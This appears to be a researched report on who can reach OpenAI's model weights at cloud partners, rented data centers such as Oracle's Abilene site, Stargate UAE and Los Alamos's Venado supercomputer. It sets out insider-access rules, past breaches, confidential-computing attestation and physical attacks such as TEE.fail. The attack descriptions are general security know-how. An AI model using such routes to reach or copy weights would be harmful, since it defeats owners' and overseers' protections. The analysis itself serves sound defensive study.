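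Google probably runs the copies of OpenAI's models that it sells, since it processes requests from Codex, as Pogorelec reported. Google Cloud's general documentation describes outside companies' models as managed services that customers reach through Google's addresses, and it promises not to share prompts or answers with third parties. Google could hardly keep that promise if OpenAI ran the servers, because OpenAI would receive the prompts. But the documentation was written before OpenAI's closed models arrived, and the Anthropic-managed option shows that Google makes exceptions. The evidence that Amazon holds the weights is much stronger, because OpenAI says Amazon manages the deployment.

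Google also plans to add what it calls Confidential Compute, which could change who can read the weights. In a typical system of this kind, the server's processor produces a signed record of the software loaded at startup. A separate key service compares the record with a list of approved software. If they match, the service releases a key that the server uses to decrypt the weights in memory that the machine's owner cannot read.

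The protection then depends on who runs the key service. Google could operate the servers without being able to read the weights if OpenAI ran the key service. If Google ran it, some of Google's administrators could presumably approve different software to get the key. The announcement describes Confidential Compute as a protection for customers' data, so Google may not intend it to cover OpenAI's weights.

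Oracle has also agreed to sell OpenAI's models through its cloud, according to DataCenterNews' *OpenAI & Oracle to offer models on OCI Marketplace* (2026). The article describes the deal mainly as a way for Oracle's customers to pay with credits they already have.

### How the terms compare

Microsoft's license, which appears to include rights to the weights themselves, is broader than any that Amazon or Google is known to have. A company that only sells access to a model needs permission to run the weights, but not to study them or build new models from them. The published guides to Bedrock and Google Cloud describe no broader rights, and they don't cover what happens to a cloud company's copy when OpenAI withdraws a model from sale.

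Under Microsoft's published rules, certain employees can see flagged prompts once a manager approves. Amazon says its operators have no technical means of access. The table shows how much the published material covers for each service.

| | Azure | Amazon Bedrock | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the models | Microsoft | Amazon | Probably Google |
| Does OpenAI receive prompts? | No | Not under the default settings | Probably not |
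| Can OpenAI's staff reach the serving accounts? | Not stated | No, under Bedrock's general rule | Not stated |
| Published limit on the cloud company's staff | A manager approves access to flagged prompts | No way to sign in to Mantle's computers | Confidential Compute planned |
| Does the limit mention weights? | No | No | No |

### What Microsoft's limits on its staff protect

Under Microsoft's stated rules, its abuse reviewers are authorized employees who look up flagged prompts one request at a time, on specially secured computers. They need "just-in-time" approval from a team manager, which means permission for a particular task at a particular time. For models deployed in the European Economic Area, the reviewers must be located there.

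Microsoft's policy across Azure is to deny its engineers access to customer data by default. When a support case requires access, Microsoft grants it for a limited time and keeps a record. Customers who turn on Customer Lockbox can approve or reject requests for access.

These controls are sensible, but they protect customer data. The weights of GPT-6 Astra in Foundry came from a supplier, so a promise about what customers upload does not obviously cover them. An insurer using Foundry could reject an engineer's request to see its claims, but it has no say over whether an engineer can open the folder containing the model.

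Fine-tuned models are a partial exception, because Microsoft makes each one available only to the customer whose data was used to fine-tune it. Microsoft says it encrypts these models at rest "when not deployed for inferencing". As with any model, the weights are still readable while the model is running.

Research weights that OpenAI keeps in its own Azure storage may have stronger formal protection. OpenAI is the customer there and the weights are its data, so Microsoft's published promises, including the default denial and the time limits, should apply. Those promises might not cover the same file in Microsoft's own service. This reading relies on what "customer data" normally means in cloud contracts, and the contract between the two companies may well be more specific.

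Microsoft's engineers probably need time-limited approval to work on any important server, including those that hold OpenAI's weights, and Microsoft would lose a great deal if a model it sells leaked. But its published procedure lets a single team manager approve a reviewer's access to prompts, which falls short of the multi-person approval that RAND recommended for copying weights at its third security level. Microsoft may have a stricter rule for weights, but its privacy documentation does not include one.

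### Microsoft's security record

Rules about staff do little to stop an intruder who can pass for an authorized user, as two state-backed groups did at Microsoft within about a year.

In May 2023, hackers whom Microsoft linked to China began reading email at several US government agencies, including the State Department. They had obtained a key that Microsoft used to sign login tokens, which show a service that a user has already logged in. The key was meant for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's checks let the hackers use it to forge tokens for government and business email as well. The State Department noticed the intrusion in June and alerted Microsoft.

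The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government and industry experts, reported in April 2024 that the hackers had reached 22 organizations and more than 500 people. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and should have retired it long before the attack, but had stopped replacing such keys in 2021 after an outage. The board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred", and that Microsoft's security culture needed an overhaul. It also criticized Microsoft for leaving a doubtful explanation of the theft on its website for months. Microsoft still did not know how the hackers had got the key.

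By the time that review appeared, a Russian intelligence group had also broken into Microsoft. Beginning in November 2023, the group guessed the password of an old test account that had no second login step and used the account to reach the email of senior executives and security and legal staff. Microsoft discovered this on January 12, 2024, and disclosed it a week later. In March, Microsoft added that the group had used what it found to access some source code and internal systems. Microsoft said it had no evidence that the group had compromised the systems it hosts for customers.

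Neither intrusion is known to have involved model weights. Still, the stolen key is a worrying precedent, because in 2024 OpenAI relied on Azure's identity checks to guard its research weights. An intruder with a forged pass would look like an authorized user, so restricting the file to authorized users would not keep them out. Researchers at the security company Wiz argued in July 2023 that the stolen key could have given access to several Microsoft services besides email. Microsoft dismissed much of their analysis as speculative.

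Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a congressional committee in June 2024 that the company accepted responsibility for every problem the board had identified. Microsoft had started its Secure Future Initiative in November 2023, and in May 2024 it expanded the program and tied part of its top executives' pay to security. It has since reported that it keeps its signing keys in dedicated hardware that replaces them automatically, and that it has removed millions of unused cloud environments like the one the Russian group entered. In 2025, it moved the signing system for consumer accounts onto confidential computing.

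Those changes address the specific failures well. But most of the evidence for them comes from Microsoft, and the board can no longer check because the government dismissed its members in January 2025.

In July 2025, the news organization ProPublica reported that Microsoft had been letting engineers in China help maintain its cloud systems for the US Defense Department. The systems held sensitive information just below the classified level. The engineers could not log in themselves, so they sent instructions to "digital escorts", US workers with security clearances who entered the commands for them. Many of the escorts lacked the expertise to tell whether a command was harmful.

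Microsoft replied that the arrangement followed government requirements, that its staff abroad had no direct access to customer data or systems, and that an internal review process screened their requests. Even if all of that was true, an escort could still have typed in a harmful command that looked routine, so an engineer who decided what a cleared escort typed had much of an administrator's power without a login.

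OpenAI's models were already on sale in Azure's government cloud by then. ProPublica did not report that the engineers in China worked on the OpenAI service, and maintaining the servers that ran it would not necessarily have allowed someone to copy the weights. But those engineers would not have appeared on a list of people with logins, so OpenAI could not have relied on such a list to know who had influence over the copies of its models in the government cloud.

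Microsoft announced on July 18, 2025, three days after the report, that teams in China would no longer provide technical help for Defense Department clouds. In August, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the department had ended the practice and ordered an outside audit of the program. Microsoft's July announcement did not mention engineers in other countries.

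## Oracle and other owners of the data centers OpenAI rents

When OpenAI rents a data center, it loads the weights onto the machines itself, so the owner does not need its own copy. The owner's staff may still be able to restart those machines, replace their parts or change the network around them. At a large site, "the owner" can mean several companies.

### Who owns what in Abilene

The best-documented site is in Abilene, Texas. It was the first data center in Stargate, which OpenAI announced in January 2025 with Oracle and the Japanese investment company SoftBank. Stargate is mostly a label rather than a company that owns data centers. OpenAI's *Stargate advances with 4.5 GW partnership with Oracle* (2025) describes it as an "overarching AI infrastructure platform" that includes deals with several suppliers. The technology writer M.G. Siegler quotes a 2025 news report that Stargate itself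 had not invested in the Abilene site.

The land belongs to Lancium, a data center developer. According to Bisnow, a property news service, Crusoe has a ground lease on the 900-acre site, which lets a tenant put up its own buildings on someone else's land. Lancium provides only the land and the power infrastructure, according to *Stargate Attracts More Funding for Texas-Sized AI Factory* (Robb, 2025). Crusoe (2025) announced that it would fund the eight buildings through a $15 billion joint venture with the investment firms Blue Owl Capital and Primary Digital Infrastructure. Oracle leases the site for 15 years, fills it with Nvidia chips and leases the computing power to OpenAI, according to the report that Siegler quotes.

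| Company | Role in Abilene | Staff on site |
|---|---|---|
| Lancium | Owns the land and supplies power infrastructure | Probably, at the substations |
| Crusoe | Built the data center and co-owns it | Yes during construction, and probably still |
| Blue Owl and Primary Digital | Helped pay for the buildings | No obvious need for any |
| Oracle | Leases the buildings and owns the chips | Almost certainly |
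| OpenAI | Uses the computers | Unknown |

The last column is mostly inference, because the companies have not published a staffing list. In a September 2025 fact sheet, Oracle (2025) promised nearly 1,700 permanent jobs across the campus and a planned expansion next door, but did not name the employers. The figure is also out of date, because Microsoft has since taken over the expansion, according to Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion*.

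It is also unclear who runs the buildings. Tom's Hardware's *Oracle hits back at Stargate data center cancellation reports* (2026) says Oracle operates the facilities, while the research group Epoch AI treats Oracle as the owner of the chips but not the operator of the site. Both could be partly right if Oracle looks after the computers and Crusoe looks after the power and cooling. The cooling system pipes liquid directly to the chips, so even then Crusoe's staff may have to work right beside the servers to fix a leak.

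Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that all eight buildings were running by November 1, 2026, with 824 megawatts of power for computing equipment. Their combined computing power is roughly that of a million H100s, an older Nvidia chip often used as a yardstick. The evidence is firmest for six buildings, because an Oracle executive told investors on September 10 that the company had delivered those to its customer. Epoch AI inferred from the pace of construction that the other two were running.

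In July 2025, OpenAI wrote that it had begun running "early training and inference workloads" in Abilene for its next-generation research. Both kinds of work put weights in the memory of chips that Oracle owns. Models still in training have not yet been released, so unreleased weights have been in Abilene. OpenAI has not said which models they belonged to, or whether the finished files stay on the site.

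Epoch AI estimates that the first building holds about 50,000 accelerators. If a model needed eight of them, the building could run 6,250 copies of it at once, and a technician working on any rack would be near a copy.

### What Oracle's staff can and cannot reach

Oracle mainly rents out servers as virtual machines or as "bare metal". A virtual machine is a slice of a server, and Oracle runs the hypervisor, the software that divides the server. A bare metal customer rents the whole server, which comes with "no hypervisor or Oracle applied software installed", according to Oracle's *Cloud Compute FAQ*. OpenAI probably rents bare metal, the usual choice for large training clusters, but neither company has confirmed this.

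On a bare metal server, OpenAI would choose the operating system and decide who can log in. Oracle's *Security Overview* offers customers an environment "fully isolated from other tenants and from Oracle staff". This is plausible for logins, but it can't be literally true of a machine in a building where the host's technicians replace the drives. There is also an exception to "no Oracle software", because the operating systems that Oracle supplies ready-made include a small Oracle program that reports performance figures. OpenAI could avoid that program by installing its own operating system.

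The weights are easiest to protect when they are stored on disk. Oracle (2024) states in a paper on its security architecture that its main storage services encrypt data by default. Oracle also runs the service that manages the keys, so the encryption reliably keeps out Oracle's own staff only if OpenAI stores its key elsewhere.

Memory is harder to protect because the weights in it are readable while the model runs. An Oracle employee without a login can't just copy them out, but someone standing at the server could attach equipment to the memory or plug in a device that reads it directly. Such an attack takes skill and might crash the server, and Oracle has cameras in its server rooms. But RAND had this kind of attack in mind when it warned that encryption alone does not stop a person with physical access.

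Firmware is the built-in software that starts a machine before the operating system loads. Oracle uses dedicated hardware to wipe and reinstall it whenever a server passes to a new customer. This protects OpenAI from anything the previous customer left behind, but it also leaves Oracle in control of the firmware on OpenAI's servers. Oracle can restart a server and trigger a reinstallation over a separate management network. An administrator who abused that power could, in theory, start a server with altered firmware and wait for OpenAI to load a model. The administrator would have to get past several controls. The network accepts commands only from a restricted set of Oracle's systems, and Oracle logs and reviews staff access to them.

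Oracle also controls the switches and network cards that keep customers apart, so it could in principle copy traffic passing through them. It encrypts the fiber links between its data centers. The architecture paper is less specific about the fast links inside a training cluster, which may carry pieces of the weights between accelerators. Oracle's security team monitors Oracle's own systems but not customers' servers, which is good for secrecy but leaves OpenAI to detect break-ins on its servers itself.

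Failed parts are a smaller worry. Oracle forbids its staff to take a drive with customer data out of the data hall. Staff put the drive in a secure bin until it can be demagnetized and shredded. Only the shredding helps with flash drives, which don't store data magnetically. A failed accelerator is less sensitive than a drive because its memory loses its contents without power.

Oracle requires approval for each person's access to a server room and limits it to the time and zones the job needs. It checks employees' criminal records and past jobs before hiring them, where the law allows. Contractors and escorted visitors may also enter Oracle's facilities, according to Oracle's *Physical and Environmental Security*. These are sensible commercial rules, but RAND's third security level calls for repeat screening every six months. OpenAI's own 2024 proposals included two-person rules and a ban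 on carrying data storage devices in or out. Oracle's architecture paper, from the same month, mentions neither.

Oracle offers some customers a service that requires its employees to get the customer's approval for access before they start work (Oracle, *Operator Access Control*, 2026). But an earlier edition (Oracle, 2024) describes the service as a control for database machines that Oracle installs at a customer's own site, so it isn't evidence about the servers in Abilene.

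All of this describes Oracle's cloud in general, and OpenAI, as one of Oracle's largest customers, could have negotiated much stricter terms. But Oracle describes the architecture paper as "not a commitment", and some of the people who keep the Abilene buildings running may work for other companies.

### Oracle's security incidents in 2025

In March 2025, a hacker offered to sell about six million records and said they came from Oracle Cloud's login servers. Oracle replied that nobody had breached Oracle Cloud and that its cloud customers had lost no data. Journalists then showed samples to some of the companies named in the records, and several confirmed that the information was real.

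In April, Oracle wrote to customers that a hacker had taken user names from two obsolete servers. It said that the servers had never been part of Oracle Cloud Infrastructure, the service that OpenAI uses, and that the passwords on them were unusable because Oracle had scrambled them. The US government's cybersecurity agency published advice that month on the danger from stolen logins. Oracle's first denial may have been correct if "Oracle Cloud" meant only the current service, but critics called this reading narrow, since Oracle had sold the older service under a similar name.

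Hackers had also broken into old servers at Oracle Health, the medical records business Oracle gained by buying Cerner, and copied patient data. Oracle discovered this in February and informed the affected hospitals privately. Over the summer, an extortion group called Clop used a flaw in Oracle's E-Business Suite, a program for running company finances and operations, to steal data from many of the organizations that used the program. The thefts became known in the fall, when Clop emailed its victims to demand money. Oracle first suggested that Clop had used flaws that Oracle had fixed in July, but on October 4 it released an emergency fix for a new flaw.

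None of these incidents is known to have involved the servers OpenAI rents. The March theft is the most relevant, mainly because Oracle was denying that anything had happened while customers had to decide whether to change their keys and passwords. OpenAI's contract may entitle it to faster and fuller warnings, but the published terms don't cover this.

### How hardware could hide weights from the host

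In its May 2024 post, OpenAI wrote that hosts must keep weights out of reach of "unauthorized cloud engineers or datacenter technicians" and of anyone who steals their passwords or recruits them. The word "unauthorized" means this requirement does not rule out access by a host's employee who has permission.

One of OpenAI's main proposals was to extend confidential computing from ordinary processors to accelerators. In a rented data center, with OpenAI in charge of the keys, it could work like this:

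1. The chip manufacturer builds a secret key into each processor and accelerator. It also issues a certificate, so that others can recognize a signature made with that key.
2. OpenAI encrypts the weights on its own systems and copies the encrypted files to the host's storage. OpenAI keeps the decryption key.
3. A server in the host's building starts a protected environment, whose memory the processor encrypts. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* explains that debugging tools, which could otherwise pause a program and inspect its data, don't work inside it.
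4. The hardware calculates a fingerprint of the firmware and software it has loaded. Changing even one character of the software would change the fingerprint. The chips sign the result with their secret keys, and this signed record is called an attestation.
5. OpenAI's key service checks the signatures against the manufacturer's certificates and compares the fingerprints with a list of approved software. It also checks that the record contains a random number it has just sent, so the host can't reuse an old one.
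6. If everything matches, the service sends the decryption key in a form that only that protected environment can open.
7. The server decrypts the weights inside the environment and encrypts them again for the trip to the accelerator. There they go into a protected area of memory. According to Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing*, hardware firewalls close this area to the host's operating system and the cloud company's administrators.

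If an Oracle administrator altered the firmware, the fingerprint would change and OpenAI's service would not send the key. The host could still switch the server off, because the system protects the secrecy of the weights, not OpenAI's ability to use them. OpenAI also suggested encrypting weights for particular accelerators, which would make a stolen copy useless on any other machine.

The method shows that the server is running approved software, but that software may have a flaw that leaks the weights. It also applies only while the model is running in the protected environment. Anthropic's paper gives insecure backups as an example of a danger outside its scope.

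Physical attack is the more serious problem for a rented data center. In October 2025, a team from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a security company published an attack called TEE.fail. The team placed a homemade device, built from less than $1,000 of parts, between a server's memory and its processor, and extracted the secret keys that Intel's processors use to sign attestations. With such a key, an attacker can make an unprotected machine look like a protected one. On AMD's processors, the team recovered keys that belonged to software running inside the protected environment. Intel and AMD replied that they do not design their processors to stop this kind of physical attack. Confidential computing is therefore much better protection against a host's remote administrators than against a skilled technician with time alone at the machine, so OpenAI would still need the guards and the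 two-person rules.

### Whether anyone protects OpenAI's weights this way

In 2024, OpenAI called confidential computing for accelerators "nascent" and wrote that its success was "far from given". OpenAI doesn't appear to have announced since then that it uses the technology to protect its own weights. It may do so without announcing it, since companies often don't disclose their defenses.

NVIDIA describes theft of weights by the owner of the infrastructure as the biggest risk for companies that supply models, and sells confidential computing as protection against it. In its own tests, NVIDIA found that models ran at up to 98% of their normal speed with the protection on. If typical results are close to that, slower service is no longer much of a reason to leave it off.

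Abilene's hardware may be a better reason for not using confidential computing there. NVIDIA offers the feature on its HGX B200 and B300 servers, for groups of up to eight accelerators. OpenAI wrote that Oracle was delivering GB200 racks to Abilene, and each of those racks links 72 accelerators. In January 2026, NVIDIA presented its next generation of racks, Vera Rubin, as the first to offer confidential computing across a whole rack. The older racks in Abilene therefore probably can't protect a model spread over all 72 accelerators in this way.

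Oracle's public offer of confidential computing is limited too. The Cloud Compute FAQ lists it only for certain servers with AMD processors and no accelerators, and an Oracle product page limits the bare metal version to select machines in select regions. Oracle engineers have published instructions on the company's blog for setting it up with B200 accelerators, so they evidently know how, but those instructions don't amount to a service that OpenAI can rent.

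OpenAI also buys chips from several makers. The newsletter writer elsiejang1 points to its deals with AMD and Broadcom, whose chips have different security designs, and argues that weights are only as secure as the least secure chip or data center that runs them. To prevent every host from getting a model's weights, OpenAI would need working protection on each type of chip that runs the model. In Abilene today, OpenAI most likely relies on conventional defenses, such as encrypted storage, control of its own logins and Oracle's rules about who enters the server room.

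### CoreWeave, Amazon, Google and the newer US sites

CoreWeave, a cloud company that specializes in AI, is one of the Stargate partners that OpenAI named in July 2025. That year, the two companies announced contracts worth up to $22.4 billion. CoreWeave rents many of its buildings from other firms, so ownership is layered much as it is in Abilene. Amazon signed a $38 billion agreement with OpenAI in November 2025 and has since expanded it. Google also began supplying OpenAI with computing power in 2025.

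OpenAI has to load weights onto these companies' machines to run or train its models there, but it doesn't publish which models run where. A supplier's machines might be handling only everyday ChatGPT traffic or training the next flagship model.

Oracle is also equipping other sites for OpenAI. Its 2025 fact sheet names Vantage Data Centers as a developer in Shackelford County, Texas, and STACK Infrastructure as a developer in Doña Ana County, New Mexico. Each is another landlord with its own employees and contractors. Oracle expected 1,600 permanent jobs in Shackelford County and 1,500 in New Mexico. Including the figure for Abilene, the total is about 4,800 jobs at three sites, although most of these workers would have no reason to touch a server.

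OpenAI may be moving toward arrangements with fewer companies between it and the servers it uses. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*, reports a lease with OpenAI itself as the tenant. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI couldn't finance its data centers* describes a broader shift in which OpenAI gave up on owning sites and focused on controlling the equipment inside them. If OpenAI controlled the servers on a leased campus, no outside cloud company would manage their firmware or network, though the landlord's maintenance staff would still be on site.

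| Supplier or site | Are OpenAI's weights there? | Are unreleased weights there? |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle, Abilene | Yes | Yes, at least during training |
| Oracle, Shackelford County | Unknown (first building due in late 2026) | Unknown |
| Oracle, New Mexico | Probably not yet | Probably not yet |
| CoreWeave | Very likely | Unknown |
| Amazon | Very likely | Unknown |
| Google | Likely | Unknown |
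| SB Energy campus | Unknown | Unknown |

The New Mexico entry describes the site as of September 2026, when Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* still listed it as under construction. The Google entry covers computers that OpenAI rents, not the models that Google sells to its own customers.

### The United Arab Emirates

Stargate UAE, a planned one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi, has drawn the most attention of the foreign sites. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) announced the five-gigawatt campus, of which the cluster is the first phase, during President Trump's visit. The Emirati AI company G42 leads the project. Its controlling owner is Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the country's national security adviser. The builder of a data center for OpenAI's models therefore answers to a senior security official of a foreign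 government, which is a different kind of risk from carelessness by a contractor in Texas.

EnterpriseAM, a business news service, reports that G42 will build the cluster and that OpenAI and Oracle will operate it. If so, G42 would own or control the site while American companies ran the computers. This would keep G42's staff from logging in to the computers, but they might still be able to enter the building.

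US officials presented control over operators as a safeguard. The National (2025) quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as writing that the government would authorize such data centers only with operators and cloud companies it had approved. He named Oracle and OpenAI among the examples. A month later, officials had still not decided on the security conditions for exporting the chips, according to The New Arab's *US UAE multi billion dollar AI data campus deal not finalised*.

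The Commerce Department approved a first large export of chips to G42 in November 2025, subject to "rigorous security and reporting requirements" that it did not publish. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) urged the department to publish them, mainly so that companies would know what to plan for. Publication would also have shown whether the requirements covered a data center's staff or only where the chips were.

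Since July 10, 2026, a new rule has allowed the Emirati government and approved companies to receive advanced AI chips without a license. Under Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), certain American AI companies and their subsidiaries qualify, as do two Emirati AI companies. The Emirati companies must become US companies by April 6, 2027, or apply again to keep their approval. Everyone else in the country still needs a license, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026).

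Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) criticizes the rule for giving away too much. It argues that G42 can now host frontier models without the security conditions attached to earlier shipments, and that protecting weights from theft may become harder because the US government has less visibility and legal authority. The article overstates how open the rule is when it describes chip restrictions as lifted, since unapproved buyers still face them. Its point about G42 is stronger, because conditions written into an export license don't apply to a shipment that no longer needs one. The government can still threaten to withdraw a company's approval, but that is a blunt way to enforce specific security rules, such as who may enter a server room.

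The rule's explanatory text covers who may receive chips but not who may work in a data center. Lutnick's statement was about operators, but an approved American operator could still hire local contractors. If the US government has set rules for screening technicians at Stargate UAE, it has not made them public.

G42 is also voluntarily piloting a system that gives American partners a live view of how the chips are used and by whom, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*. The system could reveal a banned Chinese company renting time on the cluster, but it would be much less useful against a technician who copied weights from a machine running an approved job.

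Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE in March 2026, during the war with Iran, and in April Iran's armed forces released a video that threatened Stargate UAE. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) reports that officials now expect to spread most of the campus across several locations and may put some facilities underground. More sites would mean more buildings to guard and more people with physical access. A missile strike could also leave drives in the rubble, where Oracle's rules about secure bins would be hard to follow. OpenAI would then depend on having encrypted the drives.

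It is unknown whether any frontier weights are in the UAE yet. The first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE were due to start up in 2026, and in September the first phase was still expected to go ahead with some added protection. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said the finished cluster will be able to connect every Emirati government agency to the world's most advanced models. If those models include OpenAI's and run locally, OpenAI's weights will have to be in the UAE. OpenAI published a general security statement for partner countries in 2025 but has not said whether it will train models in Abu Dhabi, which would put unreleased weights there too.

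Even less is known about other foreign sites. In 2025, OpenAI announced Stargate projects in Norway and the United Kingdom with the British data center company Nscale. An announcement is weak evidence that a site will ever hold OpenAI's weights. The expansion in Abilene, for example, went to Microsoft.

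## OpenAI models on national laboratory computers

OpenAI supplied a model for Venado, a computer the US government already had at Los Alamos National Laboratory. In Abilene, by contrast, OpenAI loads its models onto computers it rents from other companies. Venado is now used for nuclear weapons research and is not connected to the internet, so OpenAI cannot operate the model from outside.

### From the agreement to a running model

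OpenAI announced the deal on January 30, 2025. Its *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) describes a plan to "work with Microsoft" to put o1 or another o-series reasoning model on Venado. According to Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs*, both companies would deploy the model. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that it would "install" OpenAI's models and did not mention Microsoft.

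Neither company explained what Microsoft would do. OpenAI may have needed Microsoft's consent, or may have wanted its experience, since Microsoft had put GPT-4 into an isolated cloud for US intelligence agencies the year before. If Microsoft's engineers helped with the installation, they have also handled the weights.

Venado was less than a year old at the time. It has 2,560 NVIDIA chips that each combine an ordinary processor with an accelerator, and scientists had been using it for unclassified work on materials, disease and the power grid. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Venado's yearlong voyage powers vital AI science* (May 15, 2025) describes the machine as moving to a classified network. In it, Mark Chadwick, who oversees the laboratory's computing work, said the move had always been planned and the pace of AI had sped it up.

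On August 28, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that Venado was running "OpenAI's latest o3 reasoning model". The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA, 2025), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, released almost the same text but wrote "o-series" instead of "o3". "Latest" was slightly out of date, because OpenAI had released GPT-5 three weeks earlier.

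Los Alamos shares Venado with the other two NNSA laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. The announcement listed plutonium aging and protection against biological threats among the subjects researchers would study on the machine.

### How the weights arrived

In May 2025, OpenAI brought the weights of its o3 model to Los Alamos National Laboratory in locked metal briefcases, with armed security. The best account of the delivery is Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, based on a reporter's visit to the laboratory in January 2026.

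The article does not cover what happened next. OpenAI's staff may have copied the files onto Venado themselves or handed the drives to the laboratory. The files may have been encrypted. It is also unclear why OpenAI needed more than one briefcase, since a terabyte of weights would fit on a single drive. The others could have held spare copies, software or a separate decryption key.

Vox dates Venado's move to the secure network to August, but the laboratory described the move as under way in May and wrote in August that it had happened "earlier this year". Moving a supercomputer and getting it approved for secret work can take months, so both may be describing parts of the same process. If the August date is right, o3 may have spent its first three months at Los Alamos on a less restricted machine.

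The reporter arrived eight months after the delivery, so the briefcase story presumably came from people at the laboratory. OpenAI and Los Alamos did not mention it in their announcements. The story is still easy to believe, because a machine cut off from the internet can't download a model.

### What isolation changes

The weights have to stay at Los Alamos for as long as the model runs. As with Azure's isolated government clouds, OpenAI cannot remotely monitor how people use the model.

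A weapons designer's question to o3 could itself contain nuclear secrets, so OpenAI could not simply collect the logs and study them in San Francisco. To read the conversations, an OpenAI safety researcher would need both the right clearance and the laboratory's agreement that the researcher had a reason to see them.

Getting the model back would be difficult too. A drive connected to a classified computer generally has to be treated as classified from then on. If OpenAI ended the agreement, it would probably have to trust the laboratory to erase the weights, perhaps with a cleared employee watching.

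Isolation also protects the weights. A hacker on the internet has no direct route to Venado, and anyone trying to remove a large file would have to get it past the laboratory's controls on drives and transfers. The government has investigated and granted access to most of the people who could steal the weights.

People can use the model from other sites even though the system is "isolated". Vox reports that scientists, including staff at Livermore in California, use it from their desktop computers, much as other people use ChatGPT. The three laboratories must therefore have some secure connection to Venado, which lets their staff send questions without any copy of the weights leaving Los Alamos.

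### Who runs Venado and who could change the model

The public statements give much more detail about who uses the machine than about who controls it. The middle column of the table includes only what the laboratory and NNSA have published.

| Question | Stated by the laboratory or NNSA | Inferred or stated by others |
|---|---|---|
| Who administers Venado? | Triad National Security manages the laboratory | Triad's employees probably administer the machine |
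| Who may query the model? | Researchers at the three NNSA laboratories | Probably only those with a clearance and an account |
| Do OpenAI's staff take part? | The laboratory has a "partnership" with OpenAI | OpenAI promised advice from cleared researchers |
| Who approves each use? | Not stated | OpenAI promised a review but did not name the reviewer |
| Who may alter the model? | Not stated | The laboratory could, if it can read the weights |

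Triad is a contractor, so the people who maintain Venado are probably not federal employees. Hewlett Packard Enterprise built the machine with NVIDIA's chips, and either company might send technicians to repair it. Neither the laboratory nor NNSA has published a list of people with administrator logins.

In January 2025, OpenAI promised that its support for the laboratories' nuclear security work would come with "careful and selective review of use cases" and "consultations on AI safety" from researchers with security clearances. The consultations could be weekly and on site or twice a year by phone, and OpenAI, the laboratory or both could conduct the review. Because the laboratory controls the machine, it would have to enforce the reviewers' decisions.

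Los Alamos staff could fine-tune o3 on weapons data or train it to refuse fewer requests if they have readable weights and suitable software. They might not be able to if OpenAI delivered the weights encrypted, with software that only runs the model. The agreement may also forbid changes, but neither side has published it.

Vox writes that the records of more than 1,000 nuclear tests are now "training data" for AI, but this does not show that Los Alamos has retrained o3. The laboratory also trains its own models, including one with 3 billion parameters that it trained on Venado to predict how materials break. A scientist can also give o3 a secret report to read without changing its weights.

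If the laboratory fine-tuned o3 on secret data, anyone who queried that version might learn some of those secrets. The government would then have its own reason to keep the weights, and it might not let OpenAI take a copy.

### The Energy Department's rules for people with access

The Energy Department has its own security clearances because the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 puts nuclear weapons information in a separate legal category called Restricted Data. A Q clearance, roughly equivalent to Top Secret, can give access to the most sensitive Restricted Data, while an L clearance covers less. Investigators look into an applicant's finances, foreign contacts, criminal record and drug use, among other things. The government can later review the clearance and withdraw it.

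Under the need-to-know rule, someone with a clearance can see a particular secret only if the person responsible for it decides that they need it for official work. If Los Alamos applies this rule to the weights on Venado, a physicist could be allowed to ask o3 about plutonium but not to open the folder that contains its weights. Los Alamos hasn't said whether it does so.

Federal agencies must also watch for insiders who misuse their access. In 2011, the year after a soldier gave hundreds of thousands of government documents to WikiLeaks, President Obama ordered every agency with a classified network to set up an insider-threat program. The minimum standards that followed require agencies to monitor what people do on those networks. An administrator at Los Alamos who copied a terabyte of files should therefore leave a record, but someone would still have to notice it.

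The Energy Department started its program in 2014, but the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2023 that the department had still not fully implemented it. The department had not clearly defined its contractors' responsibilities, which is a significant gap when a contractor runs the laboratory. It may have fixed this since.

Los Alamos has also had a security breach of the kind these rules are meant to prevent. In 2006, police searching a mobile home near the laboratory in a drug investigation found classified documents, some of them on a portable drive. An employee of a laboratory subcontractor had taken them home, even though she had been vetted for a security clearance. The laboratory tightened its controls on portable drives afterward.

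These clearance rules require far more thorough vetting than the criminal-record and employment checks that Oracle describes for its data centers. They are less clearly suited to model weights because, unlike RAND's third security level, they don't cap how many people can copy a particular file, although Los Alamos may have set its own limit.

It is unclear whether o3's weights count as classified information, because OpenAI produced them on ordinary commercial systems and their value is as a trade secret. The laboratory probably protects every file on Venado to the machine's security standard, which would cover the weights whatever their legal status.

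### Whether a newer model has replaced o3

Neither OpenAI nor the laboratory appears to have announced a replacement. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, cited Venado as a success in a May 2026 letter to congressional leaders and named only o3, which he called "then-frontier". He was arguing that the government needed computers ready for each new generation of models. A recent upgrade at Los Alamos would have been a good example, so the fact that he didn't mention one is weak evidence that there hadn't been one.

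OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) refers to "advanced reasoning models" on Venado. The plural could mean there is a second model, or it could just be loose wording. The laboratory might also upgrade a secret system without announcing it.

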